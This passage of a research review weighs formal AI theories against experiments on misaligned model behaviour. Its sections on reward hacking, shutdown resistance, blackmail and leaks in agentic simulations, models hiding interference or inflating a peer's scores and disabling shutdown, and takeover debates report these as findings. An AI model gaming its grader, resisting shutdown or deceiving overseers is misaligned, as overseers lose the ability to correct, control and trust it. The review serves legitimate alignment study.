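Networks' ability to memorise random labels could count against statistical learning theory because people had used the theory to say what would not work. It is hard to think of a result that would have counted against Solomonoff induction in the same way. Memorising random labels is consistent with it, since no simple function produces them and the network has to learn a complex one. Context tree weighting approximates Solomonoff induction, and to some extent so do gzip, the Hutter Prize winners and the transformer. If transformers had failed and evolved programs had learned to produce language, those programs would also have had low log loss, and someone could have called them approximations. The theory ranks predictors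 by how well they predict, which anyone can measure without the theory.

Where the theory gives a rate of learning, language models don't follow it. The ideal predictor's total excess loss on a source is at most K(μ) bits, so the ceiling on its average excess falls to a tenth when the data grow tenfold. In DeepMind's scaling law, ten times the text only about halves the part of the loss due to limited data. A defender may well be right that human writing is so complex that even trillions of words are too few for the ceiling to matter, but then the theory is no guide to learning at the amounts of data developers use. In 2021, after OpenAI had published its scaling laws, Hutter built a toy model in which error falls as a power of the amount of data. The model can produce any power, depending on how quickly the items in the data become rare.

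The theory's supporters did make some claims that could have failed. Chinchilla might have done badly on images, and training a transformer on random programs might not have helped it on other tasks. Both tests succeeded, but supporters ran them in 2023 and 2024, when people already knew that language models were general. Earlier claims deserve more weight. Legg and Hutter wrote in 2007 that a program able to compress a very large body of dialogue extremely well would be able to identify which replies are probable at each point in a conversation, and they connected this with the Turing test. The year before, Hutter had funded a compression contest with his own money. Engineers had long used next-word prediction for speech recognition, but the claim that doing it well enough would lead toward general AI was new. That claim has held up better than anything else the theory-first researchers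 said about the route to general AI, though the step from GPT-4o to o3 required a kind of training that the contest never measured.

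## Which formal predictions about misaligned behaviour have held?

In his 2012 survey, Hutter imagined a humanoid robot with AIXI as its brain, placed in society. Its reward would depend on its own condition, such as its battery level, and on rewards and punishments from a teacher. He listed questions about how the robot would behave and guessed some of the answers.

| Behaviour | Hutter's guess | His reason |
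|---|---|---|
| Learning from a teacher's instruction | Yes | A proof in his 2005 book |
| Taking drugs, meaning tampering with its own reward | Likely no | It would die and lose its long-term reward |
| Copying itself | Likely yes | If it believes that copies would be useful to it |
| Improving itself | Likely yes | This raises its reward |
| Manipulating or threatening the teacher | Listed without a verdict | To get more reward |
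| Suicide | Depends on its upbringing | Yes if it expects maximum reward after death, no if it expects the minimum |
| Friendly, selfish or murderous | Open | None given |

He called the subject "essentially unexplored terrain" and wanted some of the questions answered rigorously before anyone risked the experiment. He thought mathematics could eventually settle them because AIXI is completely formal.

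There is still little evidence for some of these behaviours. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 experiments on models released up to mid-2025. They rated the evidence that models can copy themselves without help as "speculative" because the only two studies they assessed on this question point in opposite directions. Their grades describe the quality and direction of the evidence and are not probabilities. On self-improvement, the Darwin Gödel Machine did rewrite its own code, but Zhang and colleagues had set it that task, so the experiment provides little evidence about what an agent would do unprompted.

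Theorists developed four other predictions much further. They concern the reward signal, goals that are useful for almost any purpose, consistency, and human values.

### Seizing the reward signal

Alongside his "likely no" on the drugs question, Hutter cited a paper that had reached the opposite answer. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau gave an agent modelled on AIXI a "delusion box", an imaginary device that sits between the world and the agent's senses. The box at first passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can reprogram it to show anything, including a constant maximum reward.

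Suppose the agent thinks the box exists with probability P, and expects an average reward of r̄ from honest work, where the maximum is 1. If it programs the box, it expects at least P, because a real box always delivers 1. If it leaves the box alone, it expects at most Pr̄ + (1 − P), and that figure generously assumes a perfect score in every world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, when

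$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar{r}}$$

An agent that earns half the maximum by honest work switches to the box once it is two-thirds sure that the box works. One that earns 90% of the maximum has less to gain and may wait until it is 91% sure. Exploration can make either agent as sure as it needs to be, so both end up using the box.

Hutter disagrees with Ring and Orseau about the side effects of tampering. His drug user dies, while their agent keeps its ability to reason and receive information. AIXI's equation can't settle this disagreement. Ring and Orseau also considered an agent that can die because its environment can overwrite its program. In a simplified case, the best reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is survival. It sets its reward to the maximum and protects its own code.

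The problem also applied to some agents that do not seek reward. An agent whose goal depends on its observations would use the delusion box to fake them, and one that aims to predict correctly would feed itself predictable observations. Only an agent that seeks knowledge would leave the box alone. Ring and Orseau noted that a Gödel machine's proofs would not prevent any of this. According to *Delusion Box*, a short encyclopaedia entry on the idea, Yudkowsky had earlier made a similar argument about AIXI's reward channel.

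These predictions assume an agent that chooses actions by calculating how much reward they will bring. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2022 that reinforcement learning does not normally produce such agents. During training, a reward strengthens whatever computations led up to it. A robot rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin becomes better at noticing rubbish and picking it up. It might later work out that pressing a button also triggers the reward, but its training has given it no motivation to press it. Turner agreed that AIXI would seize control of its reward, but denied that real training produces systems more like AIXI as they improve.

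He has since conceded one of his supporting arguments. He had assumed that a system would have learned nothing about reward early in training, so thoughts about reward could not be among the first that training strengthened. But language models already learn about reward from text during pretraining.

Many people thought the reasoning models of 2024 and 2025 had refuted Turner, because they often engage in reward hacking, which means scoring well on a test or training signal without doing the intended task. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) cites METR's finding that frontier models did this in 0.7% of runs on a set of general tasks but in over 30% on research engineering tasks. The models showed signs of knowing that users would not want it. The paper also cites an experiment by the research group Palisade, in which OpenAI's o3 hacked a chess program in 88% of runs against a stronger opponent.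 Older chat models did so only when the experimenters nudged them.

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings, most of them unrelated to programming. In one, a customer service agent has to invite every customer to rate it, and the researchers check whether it omits the invitation more often when the customer is angry. In another, one task description is missing, and a model can pass an automatic check by inventing an answer. Every frontier model they tested exploited such flaws at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and two Claude models least often.

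They also compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning. The training raised the rate of exploitation in all four, by between 32% and 170%. The average rise across models was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. The rise was perhaps larger in coding because developers had used many coding tasks in training. Telling a model not to use the specific exploit usually reduced the rate but did not eliminate it.

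*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports reward hacking rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, the model from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, scored 0.6%. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against pooling rates from different tests or inferring from them that larger models cheat more. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which covers 21 games, reports that a model's tendency to hack in one setting does not predict its behaviour in another. This finding fits poorly with the formal argument, which implies that an agent devoted to reward should exploit every flaw it finds.

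Cheating on a test also doesn't reveal why a model cheats. It may have learned a habit that was rewarded in the past, or it may be working out what the grader (the program that scores its answers) will reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated these explanations by training two copies of a model on invented documents with opposite claims. One copy learned that graders reward finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The size of any difference in the copies' behaviour shows how far the model follows the grader.

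The researchers used two versions of o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. The models then faced a programming task they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing graders reward finishing | Broke the promise, believing graders reward honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
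| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 87% is close to how often the later version broke the promise before it read any of the documents. The larger change is therefore the fall to 9%, which suggests that much of the later version's honesty depended on whether it thought honesty would score well. The models' tendency to side with the grader on questions of coding style also grew during training, while their preferences between other authorities changed comparatively little. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the study, stresses that reward hacking and reward-seeking are separate, since a model can cheat from a narrow habit without considering its grader.

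Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks with increasingly serious opportunities to cheat, ending with a chance to edit its own reward function. The model did so in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials, which Turner cites as evidence for his view. The experiment counts against the idea that training leaves behind only task-specific habits, but it does not show a model seizing its reward signal.

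Commenters on Turner's later post, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, disagreed about whether his distinction matters. One thought that o3 cares about solving the task, but that "the task" is closer to what gets rewarded than to what people intended, which could be dangerous for similar reasons. Another pointed to a model that was supposed to speed up a program but overwrote the timer instead. Whether that counts as seizing the reward signal depends on whether the timer is part of the reward function or one of its inputs. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that related motives, such as wanting to be deployed, are about as plausible as wanting reward.

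Ring and Orseau's prediction has held in a weaker form. Strong optimisation finds flaws in how people measure success, and training can make a model attentive to its grader. But engineers did not need AIXI to learn that optimisation finds such flaws. Ring and Orseau themselves mention a robot that is rewarded for moving forward without hitting anything and learns to drive in circles.

### Goals that are useful for almost anything

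In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that, without special precautions, a robot built to play chess would resist being switched off, try to copy itself onto other machines, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. It could do this without malice or a fear of death, because it can't win games while switched off and more computing power would help it win more. Aims like these, which help with almost any final goal, are called instrumental goals.

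Omohundro also expected advanced systems to protect their measure of success from tampering, because a chess robot that fakes its victories isn't winning at chess. Ring and Orseau expected such systems to tamper with it themselves. Both can be right, because the goal of Omohundro's robot is to win actual games, while the goal of Ring and Orseau's agent concerns the signal it receives. Which prediction applies depends on what goal training has given the system, and we can't determine that from either argument.

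Turner and colleagues later turned part of Omohundro's argument into a theorem, in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. Suppose an agent can either be shut down for good or go on to choose among nine other permanent outcomes. If each of the ten outcomes gets a random reward from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the best, so avoiding shutdown is optimal for nine out of ten sets of rewards. The general proof uses the same symmetry to show that if one action leaves open a copy of every option that another does, plus others, most ways of assigning rewards favour the first action.

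The theorem needs two strong assumptions. The agent must act optimally, and its goals must come from a distribution that treats the outcomes alike. Neither assumption holds when developers train a model. If they gave the highest reward to shutting down on request, for instance, the number of other possible goals would be irrelevant. Turner later wrote that he sometimes fantasised about retracting the paper, in case it misled people into thinking they could use optimal policies to predict what reinforcement learning will produce.

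Experiments on language models have produced some of the predicted behaviour. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025) describes simulations in which 16 models had harmless business goals, then faced either replacement by a newer version or a conflict between their goal and the company's new direction. At least some models from every developer resorted to acts such as blackmail or leaking secrets when nothing else would work. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites blackmail rates of up to 96%.

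According to *Anthropic made LLMs choose between failing and misbehaving and they blackmailed executives*, a news summary, the models behaved harmlessly, with one exception, when the experimenters removed the threats. Omohundro's argument implies this, since a model that faces no threat has no reason to resist. In a later study cited in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?*, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 used sensitive information as leverage even when nothing threatened them or their goals, which fits the argument less well.

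The main criticism of these experiments is that the prompts came close to instructing the models to produce the result. Palisade had reported that some models interfere with a shutdown that would interrupt a series of maths problems. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* repeated the test with small changes to the instructions given to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and counted any response other than immediately allowing the shutdown as a failure.

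| What the model knew | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown until the warning appeared | 7% |
| It might see a shutdown message and should comply | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown took priority over the maths | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model would replace it permanently | 100% |

Each row is based on 1,000 runs. The model also always complied when the shutdown came after it had finished the problems. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini stopped resisting under the clearer instructions too, although some resistance had remained when Palisade tried its own clearer wording. The DeepMind researchers concluded that the models had been unsure which instruction took priority, and that the test gave little evidence of a survival drive.

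A commenter replied that Omohundro's argument does not depend on a survival drive. A model that avoids shutdown because it would otherwise fail at its maths is following the reasoning he described, and a clear instruction overrides that reasoning only in one case. Another commenter distinguished two versions of the prediction. In the narrow version, a model avoids shutdown when shutdown would ruin its current task. In the general version, training on many tasks makes a model value its own survival by habit. The DeepMind results are consistent with the narrow version alone. That reading seems right, and it gives Omohundro some credit. He had allowed for precautions, but a sentence in a prompt is a much simpler precaution than his paper would lead readers to expect.

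In *Understanding when and why agents scheme* (2026), Hopman, Elstner and colleagues tested agents in four realistic settings where they could scheme to preserve themselves, gain resources or protect their goals. Without special prompting, the rate of scheming was close to zero, except for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which reached 3% in one setting. Prompts that the researchers wrote to encourage independence and single-mindedness could produce high rates, but excerpts from the prompts of real products rarely did.

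Developers have also trained newer models to behave better in such tests. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran two of Anthropic's published scenarios. Every model clearly refused to commit corporate espionage, and in the blackmail scenario the models either refused or ran out of space while refusing. The paper calls for harder and less public scenarios, because models may have learned to recognise the published ones.

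In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new examples of misaligned behaviour. In one simulation, an AI research agent objected that an experiment on another model would take away that model's means of withdrawing consent, but had to help with it anyway. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the work in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 hid an intervention once. The ten other models never hid one in 200 runs, though most of them sometimes interfered openly. Lynch and colleagues caution that they had searched for a scenario that would produce failures and had tailored it to a few models, including Gemini. Gemini also said in 12 of the 20 runs that it might be in a test.

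That failure doesn't look much like an instrumental goal, because sabotaging the experiment gained the agent neither safety nor resources. The same is true of the behaviour described in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026). Dawn Song's team at Berkeley and Santa Cruz gave seven models routine jobs that would lead to another model being shut down. All seven sometimes protected the other model, for example by inflating its test scores. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown in 99.7% of trials when it had previously worked well with the other model. Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused to take part and called the shutdown unethical.

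Song's prompts did not stress the importance of any goal, so the usual criticism does not apply. But under Omohundro's argument, a model has no reason to protect another model that is no use to it, and the models sometimes protected even uncooperative ones. The researchers suggest that the models might be playing a role from their training text or applying a lesson about avoiding harm too broadly. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 31% of trials when another model was present and in 1% when it was alone. If self-preservation were mainly a means to finishing the task, the presence of another model should make little difference.

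Uuk and colleagues grade the evidence for self-preservation as "weakly plausible" and add that their review does not disconfirm the theory, since the predicted behaviour may appear only in more capable systems. That caveat is fair, but it also limits how much present systems can support the theory. The experiments show that models can reason instrumentally and sometimes act on that reasoning, but they do not support Omohundro's stronger claim that such behaviour is the default for almost any goal.

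### Consistent goals

AIXI ranks all possible futures by total reward, so its preferences are always consistent. The usual argument that other advanced agents will also be consistent is the money pump. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, and will pay $1 to swap a fruit for one it likes better. It starts with an apple. A trader offers a cherry for the apple, then a banana for the cherry, then an apple for the banana. The agent has its apple back but is $3 poorer, and the trader can start again. Agents that want to keep their money will therefore remove such cycles from their preferences. If an agent also meets a few conditions on how it treats risk, a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern implies that it behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of a single score, called its utility.

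The argument works only if the agent meets such a trader, cares about the loss, and does not see the trick coming. It also doesn't specify what the agent wants. Rohin Shah, a researcher who later joined DeepMind, pointed out in 2018 that any behaviour maximises some utility function over complete histories. An agent that keeps trading fruit at a loss may simply enjoy trading. Consistency predicts worrying behaviour only if we also assume that the utility depends on relatively simple facts about the outcome.

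In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tested whether language models have consistent preferences. They gave models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and asked which they preferred. If a model answered at random, one in four sets of three outcomes would form a cycle, in which it preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. In the largest models, fewer than 1% did. A single utility score for each outcome also predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones, and the value that larger models placed on a gamble was closer to the average value of its possible results.

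The models' consistent preferences over these outcomes are a success for the prediction, because nobody had trained the models to have them. Some of the preferences were unwelcome. GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued lives in some countries many times more than lives in others. But critics found that this ranking depended heavily on forcing the model to choose, and that GPT-4o usually treated the lives as equal when allowed to. The study also measured answers to questions rather than actions, and a model might express consistent preferences without acting on them.

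*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), by Alexander Hägele and colleagues, looked at performance on tasks instead. One of its authors was Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, the physicist behind diffusion models, who had argued in 2023 that more intelligent agents seem less coherent. The paper splits a model's errors into two parts. Suppose the right answer is 10. One model answers 13 every time, and another answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half. Both have an average squared error of 9. The first model's error is all bias, meaning a consistent mistake, and the second's is all variance, meaning that repeated attempts scatter. Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance:

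$$\text{incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}}$$

An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal should make mostly systematic errors (bias). Hägele and colleagues tested reasoning models on science questions, programming tasks and safety questionnaires, and found that errors became more incoherent, meaning less systematic, the longer a model reasoned or acted. Larger models were more coherent on easy tasks, but on hard ones they were often equally or less coherent. They concluded that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

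The result is easy to overinterpret because incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, which can rise even as a model improves. If squared bias falls from 6 to 1 and variance from 4 to 2, both have improved, but incoherence rises from 40% to 67%. A wrong answer to a science question is also weak evidence about a model's goals. The two studies can both be right, since one finds that models' stated preferences grow more consistent and the other finds that their mistakes on long, hard tasks remain scattered. AIXI cannot show this gap between preference and performance, because it has unlimited computation and always carries out its best plan.

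### Getting human values into the machine

The fourth prediction was that people would find it extremely hard to tell a machine what they value. Yudkowsky's "Magical Categories" (2008) criticised a proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard to train machines to recognise human happiness from faces and voices, and then to reward them for producing it. Yudkowsky objected that a set of examples fits many concepts. A powerful machine trained on pictures of smiling people might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces, because they match the pattern it learned. People would see at once that this is wrong, but only because they already have the concept the machine was supposed to learn.

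In his 2008 essay "Magical Categories", Eliezer Yudkowsky concluded that "the real problem of Friendly AI is one of communication", because no training data could fully mark out the boundaries of a category like "good". He also mocked the idea of making a chess program by training a neural network on winning and losing games. DeepMind's AlphaZero later learned chess largely from the results of its own games, though it also used tree search.

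In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that language models had undermined this prediction. GPT-4 could judge whether an outcome was good or bad about as well as an ordinary person, even in unusual cases not covered by any written rules. In an older parable of Yudkowsky's, a man wishes for his mother to be out of a burning building, and a machine grants the wish by blowing up the building, which throws her out. GPT-4 would recognise that the man did not want this. Barnett argued that developers now had a working function from situations to human judgements, which they could inspect and use, and that Yudkowsky and his colleagues had expected such a function to be much harder to obtain.

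Yudkowsky and others replied that they had never expected an advanced AI to misunderstand people. They worried that it would understand human values perfectly well and not care about them. The record supports both sides. The sentence about communication describes a problem of specification, as Barnett said. But in an exchange with Legg in the comments on the same essay, Yudkowsky wrote that an unfriendly AI would model human moral reasoning very accurately in order to manipulate people. Such an AI would learn what makes people approve of an action, including bribery and deception. It would have no use for knowing what they would approve of after long reflection and with all the facts.

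Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that a model can know what people want without caring about it, at least on a small scale. The reasoning models in METR's tests showed signs of knowing that their cheating was unwelcome. The later version of o3 sometimes acknowledged in its reasoning that its developers would want honesty, then broke its promise. Lynch and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 helped a company founder conceal a suspicious payment from investors in one simulation and refused in a nearly identical one. This suggests that a failure to understand was not the main problem.

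Some evidence also weighs against relying on a language model's judgement as a finished specification. That judgement may be sound on ordinary cases and still fail when another system searches for answers that score well. *Every Model Cheats* cites an experiment in which a "null" model, which does not answer the questions, scored 86.5% on a well-known comparison test by exploiting how the judging model read its input. Yudkowsky's smiley faces illustrated the same weakness. Barnett was right that models grasp human values far better than "Magical Categories" led readers to expect, which makes many everyday misunderstandings unlikely, but optimising against an imperfect judge remains a problem.

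### What the models did not foresee

In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The examples didn't mention ethics, people or AI. The model then gave malicious answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, such as saying that AI should rule over humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. When the team changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the effect disappeared, although the code was the same. They called the result emergent misalignment.

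Misaligned behaviour can also follow from reward hacking. Anthropic trained models in coding environments with exploitable flaws, similar to those it uses for its products. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* describes how models that learned to cheat there went on to sabotage safety research and feign good behaviour. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting greatly reduced this wider misbehaviour, although the model still learned to cheat. Højmark and colleagues note that undesirable effects can remain.

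Formal models of intelligence give no reason to expect either result. AIXI's goal is fixed in its equation, and experience changes only its beliefs about which programs might be the world, so learning to write bad code could not make it hostile. The remedy is also hard to explain in terms of reward, because the model gets the same reward for cheating whether or not it has been told the cheating is acceptable. The difference apparently lies in what the behaviour implies about the character the model is playing. In a 2025 study of these models, OpenAI researchers found internal patterns that corresponded to such characters, and training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore normal behaviour.

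A supporter of Solomonoff induction could offer an explanation after the fact. "Behave badly" is a shorter rule than "behave badly only when writing code for someone who has not asked for flaws", so a learner that prefers simple rules might adopt the broader one. Similarly, Anna Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that the broadly misaligned solution fitted the training data with smaller changes to the network than the narrow one did. But nobody had derived the prediction beforehand, and the explanation depends on how simple the rule is for a network already trained on many stories about villains.

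AIXI's fixed goal is part of a wider assumption that the agent stands outside its environment. The two exchange actions and observations, but nothing in the environment can change how the agent works. Ring and Orseau called this assumption unrealistic. Since AIXI is uncomputable and considers only computable environments, it cannot consider a world that contains itself. It could therefore learn that an anvil crushes computers without concluding that an anvil would end its own calculations. In 2018, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave the study of agents that are part of their environment the name embedded agency. They asked how an agent should reason when it is smaller than the world it has to model, is made of the same parts as that world, and may have to reason about copies or later versions of itself.

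Ring and Orseau stored the agent's program in the environment, where other things could read and rewrite it. To keep the mathematics manageable, they still had an infinitely fast computer outside the environment run the program. Language models run on computers inside their environment. Their developers copy them, read their internal activity, and alter their parameters, and the models increasingly reason about this. AIXI could learn from its observations that somebody was testing it, but its equation has no term through which anyone could change its beliefs directly, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3 by adjusting its parameters.

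## What does the record imply for forecasts of alignment difficulty?

Many people who argued from theory that AI would be dangerous also misjudged how engineers would build it. Some readers conclude that those warnings deserve little weight. Others think the mistake makes the outlook worse, because powerful systems arrived before any theory that could make them safe. A third group trusts particular formal results and wants to settle the rest by experiment.

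### Judging an argument by its author

The researcher Ben Garfinkel argued for giving Yudkowsky's forecasts less weight in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). Yudkowsky had begun to write as if misaligned AI were virtually certain to kill everyone, and Garfinkel worried that newcomers were adopting this estimate on trust. Garfinkel collected earlier forecasts by Yudkowsky that he considered dramatic and overconfident. In 1999, aged about twenty, Yudkowsky expected advanced nanotechnology by 2010 at the latest, and thought it would lead to human extinction by default. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. His typical scenario in 2008 was a "brain in a box in a basement", in which a few programmers with deep insights and little computing power write a program that improves itself and soon overtakes everyone.

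Garfinkel concluded only that people should give Yudkowsky's estimate no more weight than that of any other smart person who has spent a lot of time on the subject. He admitted that he had cherry-picked the examples and that Yudkowsky's record would look better in a full survey. He also took the danger seriously, putting the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century in the low to middle single digits of percent.

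Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, agreed in the comments that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but rejected the method. He argued that people who break new ground will have some bad misses, and that those without any have mostly made no big claims. He preferred to correct a person's whole worldview for overconfidence and then give it substantial weight. Rohin Shah replied that decisions often depend on the numbers. Preventing other causes of extinction matters only if humanity survives AI, so to someone who is 99.99% sure that AI will kill everyone, it is worth a ten-thousandth of what it would be if AI posed no such risk, and to someone who is 50% sure, it is worth half.

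Shah's example shows why an extreme estimate needs strong support. A history of overconfidence justifies moving such an estimate toward the middle, but it is a poor reason to dismiss an argument that readers can check. The record also gives little support to Yudkowsky's opponents, since hardly anyone foresaw the route AI took. Garfinkel notes that Hanson, who did better on compute and data, had praised Cyc, a project to type common-sense facts into a computer by hand.

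In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of doom at about 5%, questioned Yudkowsky's sense of what is technically hard. Yudkowsky had assumed that generative adversarial networks, which produce images by training two networks against each other, could not have worked on the first try. Their inventor, Ian Goodfellow, said he got them working in less than a day. Pope argued that people should test their intuitions about alignment research against ordinary machine learning, where there are far more results to learn from. This advice is sound, though one anecdote is weak evidence about anyone's judgement.

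### Counting the ways to go wrong

The most direct attack on a formal argument for danger concerns scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can pursue other aims later. Joe Carlsmith, who wrote a long report on scheming, discussed a counting argument for expecting it. A huge variety of goals would give a model a reason to scheme, and a schemer can score well in training whatever its goal is, while an honest model needs one of a few specific goals to score as well. On this argument, training therefore has more schemers than honest models to find.

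In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Pope answered that the same reasoning would imply that neural networks never generalise, because far more functions fit the training data and fail on new data than fit both. Their example was a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers to each, so the number of functions that get all 992 right has about 430 million digits. Almost all of those functions fail on other problems, but the trained network did well on problems it had not seen.

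Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed that networks can also represent bad solutions by deliberately training some that were almost perfect on the training examples but no better than chance on new ones. The bad networks' parameters were often close to those of good networks, but ordinary training avoided the bad solutions and produced networks that got 98.5% of new examples right.

Belrose and Pope blamed the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability unless there is a reason to favour some. The probabilities then depend on how one divides up the possibilities. For example, a die shows a six with probability 1/6 if the possibilities are its faces, but 1/2 if they are "six" and "not six". Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming will emerge spontaneously at 0.1% or less.

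Turner reached a similar view in 2024, and suggested that his own theorems on power-seeking were also irrelevant counting arguments. He stressed that refuting an argument for danger does not show that alignment is easy. It only removes the confidence the argument had added. He also limited his claim to pretrained models with light further training, and excluded systems that developers deliberately train to act on their own. Developers have since done much more of that training, so his criticism applies to a smaller share of the most advanced systems than it did.

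Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, agreed that counting functions does not work, but thought one could count the network's parameter settings instead. A simple function corresponds to many more settings than a complex one, which helps explain why networks generalise. Steven Byrnes added that any sensible version of the counting argument is equivalent to an argument from simplicity, and therefore doesn't predict that networks will memorise.

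Byrnes also pointed out that the training data for addition rule out nearly every simple wrong function, whereas a capable schemer gives the right answers in training whatever its goals. The data therefore cannot distinguish between its possible goals, and which one the model ends up with depends on the network's prior bias towards some goals over others. He acknowledged that this argument assumes a model that can already deceive and plan ahead, and that it has little force if scheming is out of reach for other reasons.

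Nobody has measured those prior preferences well enough to settle the matter. Mingard's group could estimate them for functions with seven yes-or-no inputs, but there is no comparable estimate of whether "be helpful" is a simpler goal than the alternatives for a network trained on much of the Web. Belrose and Pope's claim that neural networks look nothing like Solomonoff induction is too strong given Mingard's measurements, but those measurements don't show which goals are simple. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) restates the argument with the condition that there is no strong reason to expect the rarer outcome, and the two sides disagree about whether that condition holds.

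The overfitting example also gives some reason for concern about alignment. Pope wrote that experts in learning theory could easily explain why deep learning would fail, until it worked. But it was reasonable to expect overfitting before anyone knew how to avoid it. Engineers spent years finding methods that generalise, and Mingard's group could make networks generalise badly just by changing how they set the initial parameters. Trial and error solved the problem partly because the failures were obvious and a network that misreads test photographs harms nobody. The same approach will work for alignment only if developers can detect the failures and survive them.

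### Does opacity make the miss worse?

In a 2023 discussion on LessWrong, gwern argued that Yudkowsky's main objection to neural networks had been that they are black boxes, while systems designed for mathematical analysis from the start would be much easier to make safe enough to trust with great power. Neural networks came first, and they remain black boxes despite good work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside them. On this view, the failed forecast is bad news because AI developed by the less safe route.

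Opacity is central to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its online *Resources for Chapter 2* describe modern AIs as "grown" rather than crafted like traditional software. Developers understand the training procedure but little of what it produces. The book argues that the resulting preferences will have no simple relation to what developers trained for, much as evolution selected humans for reproduction and they ended up liking ice cream. It also argues that developers must solve alignment while AI is too weak to resist them, and that the solution has to work the first time an AI is strong enough to defeat humanity.

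Current networks are hard to understand, but the theory-first alternative is less attractive than the comparison suggests. AIXI's definition fits on one line, and Ring and Orseau could use that kind of definition to show why such an agent would tamper with its reward, but identifying the danger did not remove it. The agent's knowledge would also consist of a weighted mixture of programs, and nothing in the theory requires those programs to be readable, so an agent built from a transparent theory could be almost as opaque in practice as a neural network. Another participant in the LessWrong debates objected that if no other approach ever had a chance of working, it hardly matters that one would have been safer.

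Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), of the AI company Mechanize, rejected most of the book's case in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They argued that evolution is a poor model of training because it can change only the genome, which contains none of what an animal learns during its life, whereas gradient descent adjusts the whole network directly. They thought a child's upbringing was a closer parallel, since someone raised in a culture that condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too. Pope had made the related point that people wanted more ice cream because they had eaten it and found it rewarding, not because they had learned to like gazelle meat and then unexpectedly switched.

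The distinction between genomes and networks is a good reason to distrust the evolutionary analogy, but it does not make the results of training easy to predict. After Betley's team trained GPT-4o on insecure code, it produced answers claiming that AI should rule over humans, which hardly anyone would have guessed from the training examples.

Barnett and colleagues also objected to how Yudkowsky and Soares use evidence. The book's online appendix lists incidents such as blackmail, cheating on programming tasks and antisemitic posts by the chatbot Grok as signs of "alien drives", but Barnett and colleagues replied that all of these are recognisably human. Yudkowsky and Soares give little weight to a model's friendliness because developers trained it to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues answered that one could equally suspect that a co-worker who brings in cookies is planning to poison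 the office. The comparison leaves out how much people already know about human motives. Still, a theory is very hard to test if its proponents count bad behaviour as support and discount good behaviour.

Their most important disagreement is over whether developers get only one attempt at aligning a powerful AI. Barnett and colleagues expect AIs to pass through a long middle range of capability in which they are hard to control but cannot take over the world, and compare such AIs to Microsoft today. They argue that developers could meanwhile observe and correct problems, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Yudkowsky and Soares reply with a story in which dragons turn on their owners once grown, whether they grow quickly or slowly.

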